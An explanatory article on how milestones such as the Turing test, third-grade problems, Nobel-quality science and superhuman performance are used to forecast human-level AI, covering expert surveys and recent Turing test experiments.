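# Milestones for human-level AI: the Turing test, school problems, Nobel-quality science and superhuman performance as forecasting yardsticks

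## How a milestone turns "human-level" into something that can be forecast

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across a broad range of mental work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means nearly the same thing, while superintelligence usually means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Researchers have been guessing at dates since at least 1972, when Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine intelligence, asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years would pass before computers showed "intelligence at adult human level". The largest group, a quarter of respondents, answered more than fifty years, according to Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

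Michie's question didn't specify what event would count as reaching human level. A respondent who answered "twenty" and one who answered "fifty" may have disagreed about the speed of research or had different machines in mind, and their answers don't show which. This ambiguity mattered little while every machine fell short on any reading of "human-level", but it matters now. When a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar claim, and neither man gave a definition, test or threshold, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating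 Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought such declarations premature, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. Without an agreed event, no observation of Astra could show who was right.

A milestone is a describable event, such as passing a stated test, whose date a forecaster can try to predict. Its resolution criteria are the written conditions for deciding whether and when it has happened. Forecasters have based milestones on several kinds of performance, or yardsticks. A 2009 survey used conversation, schoolwork, Nobel-quality science and superhuman performance.

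### What a forecast of an event contains

A forecast of an event gives, for each date, the probability that the event will have happened by then. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked machine-learning researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The term refers to machines that equal or beat human workers, though its exact definition varies between surveys. The researchers' combined forecast gave HLMI a 5% chance by 2030, 18% by 2040, 34% by 2050 and 50% by 2060. The same forecast can be stated as the year when each probability is reached, which is 2034 for 10%, 2060 for 50% and 2107 for 90%. The probability never falls at later dates, since whatever has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050, but it may level off below 100% if the forecaster thinks the event might never happen.

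Forecasters usually summarize their predictions by giving the years by which they think a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. If the 10% year passes without the milestone being reached, that does not make the forecast wrong, because the forecaster gave that outcome a 90% chance.

Müller and Bostrom put the question in this form to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses. The median years were 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Half the respondents therefore chose a 50% year before 2040 and half chose a later one. The mean 50% year was 2081. The form accepted any year from 2012 to 5000, so a few remote dates make the mean much later, and no equally early dates can offset them. Respondents could also tick "never", and 28 did for the 90% question. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages. Counting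 "never" as later than any year could only move the 2075 median later.

Forecasts from larger surveys depend on how analysts process the answers as well as on the answers themselves. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, each respondent gives three pairs of year and probability. Analysts fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) stresses that both steps require judgement. In the 2023 edition, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the combined forecast was a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

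### The four choices inside a milestone

Whoever writes a milestone has to specify the task, which humans the system is compared with, the test conditions, and who decides whether the system has met the milestone. Most disputes over "human-level" come from disagreement about one of these.

Specifying the task is harder than it looks. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that can carry out most human professions "at least as well as a ...", and afterwards wished they had been clearer about "most". It could mean most of the professions on a list, or the professions that most working people do. A machine that mastered hundreds of rare desk specialisms but could not clean, drive or nurse might meet the first definition but not the second. The scope of the task also changes over time. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes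 how common definitions of AGI dropped physical work after machines kept struggling to handle objects, and narrowed towards what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

The reference human is the person or group a machine is compared with. One expert who replied to Müller and Bostrom could not say what a "typical human" is. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools that "human-level" has no fixed reference point and is only a sociological comparison. This seems right in theory, but a forecaster can still use a sociological comparison if someone states which people are meant. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) specifies a "well-educated adult". Rohrer's *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark* discusses grading machines against typical humans of different ages, which would give a system a cognitive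 age instead of a pass or fail.

Test conditions include the time allowed, the tools, the number of attempts and any human judges. They can matter as much as the system being tested. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which a program must explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal without verbal instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it through the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. AGI Society reports that it scored 99.9% through another harness, which preserved the model's reasoning between requests. A 90% milestone would therefore be met with the second harness but not with the first.

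Someone must then decide whether the milestone has been met, and may have a stake in the outcome. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) discusses leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion of profit. Under their agreement, Microsoft would not benefit from any AGI OpenAI produced, so declaring AGI would have shifted money between the two companies even if the technology had not changed.

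An invented example shows how each choice can decide the outcome. Suppose a firm has a translation program called Tolk, and the milestone is for Tolk to translate 100 Portuguese business letters into English with at most as many serious errors as a typical professional translator. Tolk and the translator may both consult a database of terms, each gets one attempt, and the clients who receive the letters count the errors. In the table below, each row after the first changes one choice.

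| What changes | Tolk's errors | Reference human's errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 6 | Pass |
| Task: contracts replace half the letters | 11 | 7 | Fail |
| Reference human: the best translator at the agency | 4 | 2 | Fail |
| Test conditions: no database for either side | 9 | 8 | Fail |
| Who decides: examiners who also count a wrong tone as a serious error | 13 | 7 | Fail |

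Tolk is the same program in every row, so two forecasters who gave different dates for "human-level translation" might have agreed about Tolk and only had different rows in mind. Some of the real disagreement about AGI is of this kind, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked. But the report also finds that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition. Fixing the event removes the disagreement over definitions and makes the rest easier to see.

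### Nested milestones

Some milestones contain others. If reaching B implies reaching A, then for every year t

P(B by t) ≤ P(A by t).

Every possible future in which B has happened by year t is also one in which A has happened by then, so none of B's 10%, 50% and 90% years can come before the matching year for A.

Take three thresholds for the letter-translation test, with everything else about it unchanged. A is making no more serious errors than a typical professional, B no more than the best living translator, and C none whatever. A program that reaches C has reached B, and one that reaches B has reached A. A forecaster might give these probabilities:

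| Milestone | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: typical professional | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| B: best living translator | 10% | 30% | 50% | 75% |
| C: no serious errors | 2% | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The forecaster gives a 50% chance of reaching A by 2035, B by 2040 and C by 2050, so her dates for "human-level translation or better" span fifteen years, although her view of the technology is the same for all three. Subtracting her probabilities for 2040 gives a 30% chance that no program has reached A by then, a 20% chance of A without B, a 25% chance of B without C, and a 25% chance of all three.

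Now suppose she raises her probability of C by 2035 to 40% and leaves B at 30%. A trader could buy a ticket from her for 30 cents that pays a dollar if B happens by 2035, and sell her one for 40 cents that pays a dollar if C does. If C happens, B has happened too, so the dollar the trader collects on B covers the dollar he owes on C. The trader gains at least 10 cents whatever happens, so her two probabilities are inconsistent.

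Real milestones rarely nest so cleanly. Müller and Bostrom thought that HLMI in their sense "very likely implies" being able to pass a classic Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. "Very likely" still gives a lower bound on the probability of passing the test (A) given a forecast for HLMI (B), but a weaker one. If a fraction q of the futures with B by time t also contain A by then, P(A by t) is at least q × P(B by t). With q at 0.9 and B at 50%, A must get at least 45%. The rule applies to events as defined by their resolution criteria, so it can fail even when one ability implies the other. If the criteria for A require somebody to stage and publish a long test with expert judges, B may be recorded first because nobody ran the test for A.

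The rule is also useful for checking surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance that HLMI would arrive by 2061, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the same survey, the 50% point for full automation of labour, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, was 122 years away. If machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation remains. Either the answers broke the rule or respondents took an occupation to include something beyond its tasks.

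### Precision against coverage

A good milestone should be easy to resolve and should stand for the ability people care about, but these aims conflict. Rohrer lists seven properties of an ideal AGI benchmark, including fitness (success on it solves the right problem) and breadth, but also specificity, low cost and simplicity. Seeking low cost and simplicity tempts people towards narrow tests, and he warns that human-level performance in a narrow area, such as chess or medical diagnosis, has not generally carried over to other tasks. He illustrates poor fitness with a company that measures safety by counting reported injuries, where the easiest way to excel is for nobody to do any work.

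A precise test of AI carries the same risk, and a famous test carries more of it because developers can aim at it. The $100 billion profit threshold is about as precise as a milestone gets, since accountants could check whether a company had met it. But a company might earn the money from many narrow products, or build a very general system and earn much less.

Broad descriptions avoid that failure but are harder to judge. "Most human professions" covers far more of what people mean by human-level than any single exam does, but it cannot be tested quickly, and reasonable people will interpret a partial result differently. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded in 2024 that he and his interviewer would probably not agree on the month or even the year in which AGI arrived. Combining several precise tests is a compromise, but it changes how the forecast must be calculated.

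The laboratories' one-line definitions are among the broadest. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that beat humans "at most economically valuable work". Matching humans is therefore not enough, and the Charter doesn't specify which humans AI must beat. Google (2025) defines it as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", which drops the economic condition and requires AI only to match humans. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, requires much more than his company's definition does. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, he required "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all", including the ability to produce a new theory of physics on the scale of general relativity and a new genre of art. He also required physical skill.

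Kantrowitz suggested that many would call such a system superintelligent. Hassabis refused the label because individual humans have done each of these things. But no individual has done all of them, and a machine that equalled Einstein, Mozart and an elite athlete would surpass every person who has ever lived. Whether the label fits depends on whether the machine is compared with one person or with the whole species, and the term "human-level" does not specify which.

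Dates attached to such definitions are hard to compare. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that by October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within the same interval. The two intervals start 21 months apart and refer to different events.

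Hassabis has also proposed the Einstein Test, which is much closer to a milestone. A system would be trained only on what people knew by 1911, then tested on whether it could derive general relativity independently. This specifies the task, the reference human and the main test condition, though he would still need to say who judges whether the derivation was independent. A system could pass and still not meet his broader definition, for example if it couldn't compose good music.

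## The 2009 survey that put four yardsticks side by side

In March 2009, researchers who wanted to build AGI met in Washington for AGI-09, the second annual Conference on Artificial General Intelligence. Ben Goertzel, Ted Goertzel and Seth Baum asked 21 of the participants when AGI would arrive. Ben Goertzel is a computer scientist who helps steer the conference series, his father Ted is a sociologist, and Baum had held a fellowship in research on global environmental change. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine article, gives the highlights, and *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), a journal paper, gives the full results.

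The same 21 people dated all four milestones in the 2009 survey, so differences between the dates can't come from a change in who answered. When two separate surveys give different dates for human-level AI, the difference may come from the milestones or from the respondents.

### The panel and the questionnaire

Eleven of the 21 experts worked or studied in academia, all in AI or a neighbouring field: six doctoral students (more than a quarter of the whole group), four faculty members and a visiting scholar. Three led research at independent AI organisations and three at information technology organisations. The rest were two researchers at major corporations, a senior administrator at a nonprofit and a software patent attorney. All 21 had thought about AGI before, and all but four said they were actively doing AI research.

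The authors adapted their questionnaire from earlier expert elicitations, which are structured ways of collecting specialists' probabilities on questions that measurement can't yet settle. They drew mainly on one in which climate scientists judged how airborne particles affect the planet's heat balance. For each milestone, respondents gave a "best guess" and the years by which it had a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance of happening. Someone who answered 2018, 2025, 2050 and 2080, for example, would be giving the milestone an even chance of arriving between 2025 and 2050.

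The respondents gave a "best guess" rather than a 50% year, the year by which they thought a milestone had an even chance of being reached. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), a summary by a project that collects AI forecasts, treats the two as the same. But "best guess" could also mean the single most likely year. For an event that might be long delayed, that year usually comes before the 50% year, because the late possibilities are spread thinly over many decades. AI Impacts noticed that one respondent, Participant 17, seemed to mean something other than an even chance, and judged the other answers consistent with the 50% reading. This check is weak because it rules out that reading only when a best guess falls outside the respondent's own 25% to 75% range, and a guess inside the range could have either meaning. If some respondents meant the most likely year, the medians below are a little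 early.

| Milestone | Wording in the magazine article | Median 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| Third grade | "solving problems as well as a third grade elementary school student" | 2030 |
| Turing test | "carrying on a conversation well enough to pass as a human" | 2040 |
| Nobel-quality science | "performing Nobel-quality scientific work" | 2045 |
| Superhuman AI | "going beyond the human level to superhuman intelligence" | 2045 |

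Müller and Bostrom report the first three medians, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the fourth. Sources describe the milestones slightly differently. The magazine article refers to solving problems as well as a third-grader does, AI Impacts to passing an online third-grade test, and Müller and Bostrom to passing an end-of-year exam for nine-year-olds. At least one respondent thought the difference between passing a child's exam and solving problems as well as a child might decide which milestone came first.

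### What the dates show

Going from the earliest milestone to the latest moves the median by fifteen years. For the Turing test alone, the median 10% year was 2020 and the median 90% year was 2075, according to AI Impacts, which is a span of 55 years. So the choice of milestone mattered to these respondents, but it mattered much less than their uncertainty about when a machine would pass the Turing test. (Each median is the middle answer to a separate question, so 2020, 2040 and 2075 need not form any one person's forecast.)

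Respondents were deeply split on superhuman AI, which the median date of 2045 does not show. The magazine article included a chart of best guesses. One blogger, in a post also called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), counted fifteen respondents on it who expected a machine to pass the Turing test by the 2040s. For superhuman AI, he counted eleven by the 2040s and nine who answered "never". These counts are second-hand, but they fit the reported median. With 21 answers, the median is the eleventh-earliest, which on this count is the last answer before 2050. If two of those eleven people had answered "never" instead, the median would have been "never".

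The chart also suggests why superhuman AI and Nobel-quality science share a median. In *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, posted on the technology forum Slashdot, destinyland counted seven respondents who expected Nobel-quality work within twenty years. Five of them expected superhuman intelligence along with it, so most of those who thought machine scientists were close evidently didn't expect AI to stay at the human level for long.

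### Why the respondents disagreed about the order

Children learn to hold a conversation long before they can do important science, so human development suggests that AI would pass the Turing test well before it reached the Nobel milestone. The medians come in that order but are only five years apart. Individual respondents often disagreed with the order, and Goertzel and colleagues write that they found it somewhat surprising. The respondents agreed only that superhuman AI would come last or at the same time as another milestone, which leaves six possible orders for the other three if no milestones coincide.

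Even that agreement follows almost by definition, since a system that exceeds humans altogether should also be able to solve school problems and do Nobel-quality science. The Turing test is the one possible exception, because a machine might think better than any person and still be bad at impersonating one.

Several respondents used this kind of reasoning to put the Nobel milestone before the Turing test. One argued that a machine has to "skillfully hide" its mental superiority to pass as human. If a judge asks it to multiply two eight-digit numbers, an instant correct answer gives it away, so it needs to know how slowly and how badly a person would do the multiplication. Another respondent thought that passing the test takes the same types of intelligence as Nobel-quality science, and that the machine must also fake irrationality, imperfection and emotion. A third pointed out that people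 get bored, lose track and think about sex, all of which would probably interfere with scientific work.

These arguments are right that impersonation is an extra skill, but it is much less clear that a machine needs a scientist's intelligence before it can start impersonating people. Almost everyone can pass as human in conversation, including the vast majority who can't do Nobel-quality science, so a judge comparing the machine with an ordinary person has no reason to demand a discovery from it. A machine could therefore be intelligent enough to pass while falling far short of a scientist. Goertzel and colleagues add an economic point, that nobody has a compelling reason to pay for a machine that disguises its abilities. This is a claim about what people will choose to build, and it fails if the ability to imitate people is a by-product of something developers want for other reasons.

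The respondent who made the point about boredom and wandering attention later identified himself on his blog. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), which takes its title from the magazine article, he explained that he had always assumed the judges would know enough about psychiatry, the brain and AI to expose a sub-human machine quickly. This made his test much harder than an ordinary chat, which helps explain why he expected machines to pass it late.

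He also found it odd that 42% of the panel expected a machine to pass the Turing test in ten to twenty years, while only 38% expected the third-grade milestone in that period. He wondered whether his colleagues were thinking of ELIZA, a 1960s program that persuaded some people they were reading messages from a human doctor. On a panel of 21, though, the percentages represent nine people and eight people. The comparison also leaves out anyone who expected the third-grade milestone in less than ten years, and the median of 2030 suggests that some did.

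The argument for putting third grade first was that a machine might pass the exam through "advances in natural language processing", without being as intelligent as a third-grade child. The exam would then require less than the ability it stands for, so machines would reach that milestone early. The respondents who put the Turing test late thought, by contrast, that it requires things nobody needs from an intelligent machine. A forecaster could consistently accept both arguments and expect third grade first, then Nobel-quality science, then the Turing test.

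Goertzel and colleagues concluded that the milestones may be reached in any of several orders, depending on how AI develops. The panel had no shared view of how it would develop, either. Probability theory drew the most support of the specific techniques on the questionnaire, but no technique convinced more than a few respondents. Most favoured combining many approaches in one design. A few thought robotics was the right path to AGI in the fairly near term, and the others thought AGI could probably be achieved without it.

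### A hundred billion dollars a year

Participants also estimated how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year. Because of a misprint, the question sometimes said $1 billion, so the answers mix responses to both amounts. AI Impacts reports that the dates moved by only a few years. The misprint weakens this as evidence about the effect of $100 billion, since anyone who read the smaller figure was considering a much more modest programme.

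The respondents' comments help explain the small shift. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers, which can't be bought on demand. One thought AGI would develop through successive generations of tools, which would need time to mature even in a crash programme. Others expected a large increase in funding to do harm by turning scholars into administrators or helping a dominant school suppress dissent. Several recalled well-funded efforts that had followed a single approach and failed, such as Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, and several preferred giving modest sums to many groups with different ideas.

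Goertzel and colleagues think these doubts are probably sincere, because the respondents stood to gain most from the extra funding. That assumes the money would have reached them. Baum and colleagues note that work on human-level AI was then a small part of the field, and researchers in a small part of a field may reasonably expect a giant programme to fund somebody else's approach. Many respondents feared that funders would choose badly, which is as consistent with expecting to be passed over as with disinterested scepticism.

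The respondent with the blog was far more hopeful that money could bring AGI much closer, provided the right people got it. He objected to the imagined programme's aim and its size, calling $100 billion "a little rich", and thought the right team could build AGI in ten years for well under $500 million. Since a government wouldn't know who the right people were, he proposed spending $2 to $4 billion over the decade, starting with $10 to $30 million for each of several teams and then moving money towards the most promising.

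### How much weight 21 answers can bear

If the 21 respondents had been a random sample of everyone working towards AGI, each answer would have had an even chance of falling before or after that larger group's median. There would be about a 1.3% chance that five or fewer answers fell before the median, and the same chance that five or fewer fell after it. The range from the sixth-earliest answer to the sixteenth would therefore contain the larger group's median about 97% of the time. For superhuman AI, on the blogger's count, that range runs from some year before 2050 to "never".

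The sample was not random. People who attend a conference on building AGI mostly think somebody can build it, and AI Impacts considers them "highly selected" for optimism about the date. A later survey by Müller and Bostrom gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. People who had attended AGI conferences in 2012 gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The median was 2048 among participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among both Greek AI researchers and the most-cited authors in the field. The AGI group was also the most likely to reply, as *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out, so it supplied 72 of the 170 responses. If the AGI-09 panel leaned the same way, its dates may be roughly a decade earlier than the wider field would have given. A poll at the 2011 conference produced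 fairly similar results from 60 people, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*, but it drew on the same community, so it can't correct for the bias.

The AGI-09 respondents were more optimistic than the mostly mainstream AI researchers polled in 2006, though Goertzel and colleagues present the two sets of results as broadly in line. Most of the AGI-09 respondents expected a machine to pass the Turing test by the 2040s. In the 2006 poll, 41% thought computers would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% answered "never".

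The respondents answered on paper and not anonymously. Müller and Bostrom list the response rate as unknown, so there is no way to tell how many participants declined or whether sceptics were more likely to decline. A doctoral student who doubted the whole enterprise might also have hesitated to say so to Ben Goertzel, a leading figure at the conference, though the nine "never" answers on superhuman AI suggest that plenty of respondents felt free to express doubt. Because the surveyors knew who had answered, they could ask individuals follow-up questions. The disagreement over the order of the milestones would be very hard to interpret without the respondents' reasons.

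The most serious problem with comparing the milestones is that respondents had different Turing tests in mind. When some asked what the term meant, the authors told them orally to think of a one-hour test rather than a five-minute one, which a chatbot might pass with tricks. The others had to decide for themselves. AI Impacts infers from the paper that the authors were thinking of normal social conversation. Müller and Bostrom read them as assuming that the test captures all intelligent human behaviour and nothing else, and the respondent with the blog had pictured a panel of expert interrogators. A machine might manage five minutes of small talk many years before it could pass an hour-long test with such a panel. Some of the respondents who disagreed about whether the Turing test would be passed before or after AI produced Nobel-quality science may have been predicting dates for different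 tests.

The same ambiguity affects the survey's questions about danger. Respondents estimated how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AGI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the United States military or a company seeking profit. Four respondents put the chance above 60% whoever built it. Only four gave the same figure for all three builders, and some worried more about people misusing AGI than about the AGI itself. One respondent predicted that within thirty years computers would probably do virtually all trained intellectual work for pennies an hour. There seems little reason to expect consequences on that scale from a program that could only get through five minutes of conversation, so these respondents were probably imagining a machine far more capable than the shortest version of the test requires.

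## The Turing test: passing as human in conversation

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test that now carries his name in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He based it on a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" if a machine took the man's place. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, treat this comparison as the scoring rule. On their reading, the machine plays against a human of either sex and passes if interrogators identify it no more reliably than they identify a man pretending to be a woman.

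Turing wanted to replace the question "can machines think?". If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", he argued, one might as well settle it with an opinion poll. The game instead lets observers count how often interrogators fail to tell the machine from the human. The players communicate in writing so that the machine's intellectual abilities affect the result but its looks and voice don't. The interrogator can raise almost any subject, so the machine can't prepare for a single task. If people still couldn't tell the two apart, Turing thought, they would have no grounds for calling the human intelligent but not the machine.

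Turing also forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. This is much more lenient than the test's scoring rule, though many later writers have taken 70% for the pass mark. When Temtsin and colleagues had 37 interrogators play the man-and-woman game, 43% identified the man, which is statistically no different from guessing. By that standard a machine has to win about half its games to pass, whereas winning 30% would fulfil Turing's forecast. In a 1952 radio discussion, a colleague asked him about a contest with no questions barred. Turing thought it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance, which is at least half a century later than his forecast for the five-minute version.

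### How the settings change the test

The simplest setting is the length. Take an invented machine that each question has a 5% chance of exposing, independently of the others, and a judge who guesses if no question has exposed it. After n questions, the probability of a correct verdict is

1 − ½ × 0.95ⁿ.

After four questions, roughly what a judge can ask in five minutes, the judge has a 59% chance of being right. After eleven questions, or about fifteen minutes, the chance is 72%, and after two hours at the same pace it is over 99%. This machine would fulfil Turing's forecast in a five-minute test but not in a fifteen-minute one. If each question had no chance of exposing the machine, rather than a 5% chance, the judge would do no better after two hours than after five minutes.

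Tests also differ in the number of participants. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one partner and says whether it is a human or a machine. Judges in such tests often take real people for machines, so a machine can score above 50% and still seem less human than people do. This happened in Jones, Rathi and colleagues' *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2025), where judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of five-minute conversations but recognised actual humans about two-thirds of the time. In a three-party test, the judge chats with a human and a machine at the same time and must pick which is the human, so if the machine is picked 50% of the time, judges can't tell the two apart.

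Other formats differ more from Turing's. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes *Human or Not?*, an online game with more than 1.5 million players, which gave people two minutes with one partner. They recognised bots 60% of the time. The paper's own test put participants in rooms of four for three minutes, after which everyone, human or machine, had to name the humans. This is closer to an online group chat than to an interrogation, since nobody is assigned to ask questions.

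The difficulty of the test also depends on the judges. Turing said in 1952 that the interrogator should not be an expert on machines, so a panel of AI researchers makes the test harder than the one he described. In an adversarial Turing test, the organisers tell judges to ask questions chosen to expose the machine. A cooperative judge who makes small talk about someone's weekend may never test anything the machine does badly.

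### A prize, a schoolboy and a bet

The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, shows how poorly chosen rules can weaken a test. At first, jurors had to keep to a single topic chosen by each contestant. They ranked the contestants by how human they seemed, and the best program won a bronze medal whether or not it had fooled anyone. A silver medal required a program to convince half the jury. Nobody won it, though the forecasting platform Metaculus still uses the silver standard in one of its questions about general AI. The gold medal also required a robot body. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) lists the usual complaints, which were that the contest rewarded gimmicks in the style of the 1960s chatbot ELIZA and relied on untrained judges who decided quickly. Awarding a prize every year to the best program, even when the whole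 field was poor, gave programmers a good reason to polish such tricks.

In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy and convinced ten of thirty judges in five-minute conversations. The judges were right 67% of the time, just under the 70% in Turing's forecast. Two more correct judgements would have raised the figure to 73%, too high for the organisers to claim a pass. The Turing scholar Jack Copeland objected that they had mistaken the forecast for the test's scoring rule. He also thought the persona made judges more tolerant of bad answers. A child writing in a foreign language can misunderstand a question, know very little and change the subject without seeming less human, so the programmers' choice of persona made the test easier to pass.

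In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a machine would pass a much harder version of the test by the end of 2029, with Kurzweil betting that one would. Three judges each interview the machine and three humans, spending two hours with each. The machine must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the humans. A persona like Goostman's would help little here, because a supposed schoolboy who evaded questions for two hours would stand out beside three cooperative adults.

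Three judges are still a small panel. A machine with an independent 30% chance of fooling each judge would fool two or more about 22% of the time. The ranking rule gives some protection against such luck, and repeating the whole test would too.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

In March 2025, Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, reported in the preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that language models had won the three-party game. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, appeared in May 2026 and added a longer experiment.

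Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates from their university and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human witness, the person the judge compares with the machine. Judges saw both conversations side by side in an interface like a messaging app and had up to five minutes before choosing the human. The machines' replies were delayed according to message length so that their speed would not identify them. The analysis covers 1,023 games. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages, so a typical judge had very little evidence.

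The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, included to check that judges could catch an obviously weaker program. In a basic prompt, Jones and Bergen told the three language models that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator they were human, and gave them some background about the game and recent news. GPT-4.5 and LLaMA also played with a longer prompt that added a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study.

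| System | Judges chose it as the human | Judges were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 21% | 79% |

The last column can be compared with Turing's forecast that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time. The first four rows are all below 70%, including the two in which the models had no persona, so his forecast for about the year 2000 had come true by 2025. Only the two systems with a persona met the stricter standard of 50%.

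The judges' 27% accuracy against GPT-4.5 is also well below chance. GPT-4.5 played 254 games with the persona, and no judge met it more than once. Judges tossing coins would have picked it as the human in about 127 of those games, give or take 8, but these judges picked it in 185. GPT-4.5 was therefore not strictly indistinguishable from a human. The judges were responding to a real difference between the two witnesses but misinterpreting it, and reversing their verdicts would have made them right 73% of the time.

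Rahimov and colleagues argue that a score like this is a sign the experiment was badly run, because a perfect imitation can only tie with a real person. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem. If two real people competed as witnesses, one might well win most of the time because of personality or writing style. This reply is convincing, because a judge can only compare each witness with his own idea of a person, and a machine can fit that idea better than a real person does. Jones and Bergen also suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as the machine if they too had been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old.

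GPT-4.5 won most of its games against both groups of judges, but LLaMA's result is weaker. LLaMA won 65% of its games against Prolific judges but 45% against undergraduates, who may have done better because they could ask fellow students about campus life. Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, which is easier than showing that there is no difference.

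One could ask whether the credit belongs to the models or to whoever wrote the persona. Jones and Bergen point out that ELIZA also runs on instructions written by humans, and that a language model without a prompt would fail trivially by identifying itself as an AI. They concede that the models couldn't work out from the basic prompt how to seem human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human-like but may be less able to figure out what that takes.

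For the longer experiment, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 more people from Prolific and ran 396 games, each lasting the full fifteen minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and played with the same persona. Judges chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games, LLaMA in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The difference between GPT-5's rate and chance was borderline significant.

The drop from 73% to 59% can't be attributed to the extra time alone, because the model changed too. LLaMA allows a cleaner comparison, since it had the same kind of persona prompt and judges from the same website both times. Its win rate fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the 15-minute games, where judges still did no better than guessing. With about 150 games at each length, the drop could easily be luck, but it is what one would expect if more time helps judges.

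### Longer and stricter tests

Temtsin and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. They ran 37 three-party games with GPT-4-Turbo, without a time limit, at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments, in keeping with Turing's remark about experts. Thirty-six of the 37 judges identified the machine, taking 14 minutes on average. The man-and-woman game took 24 minutes and was much harder, as the 43% shows.

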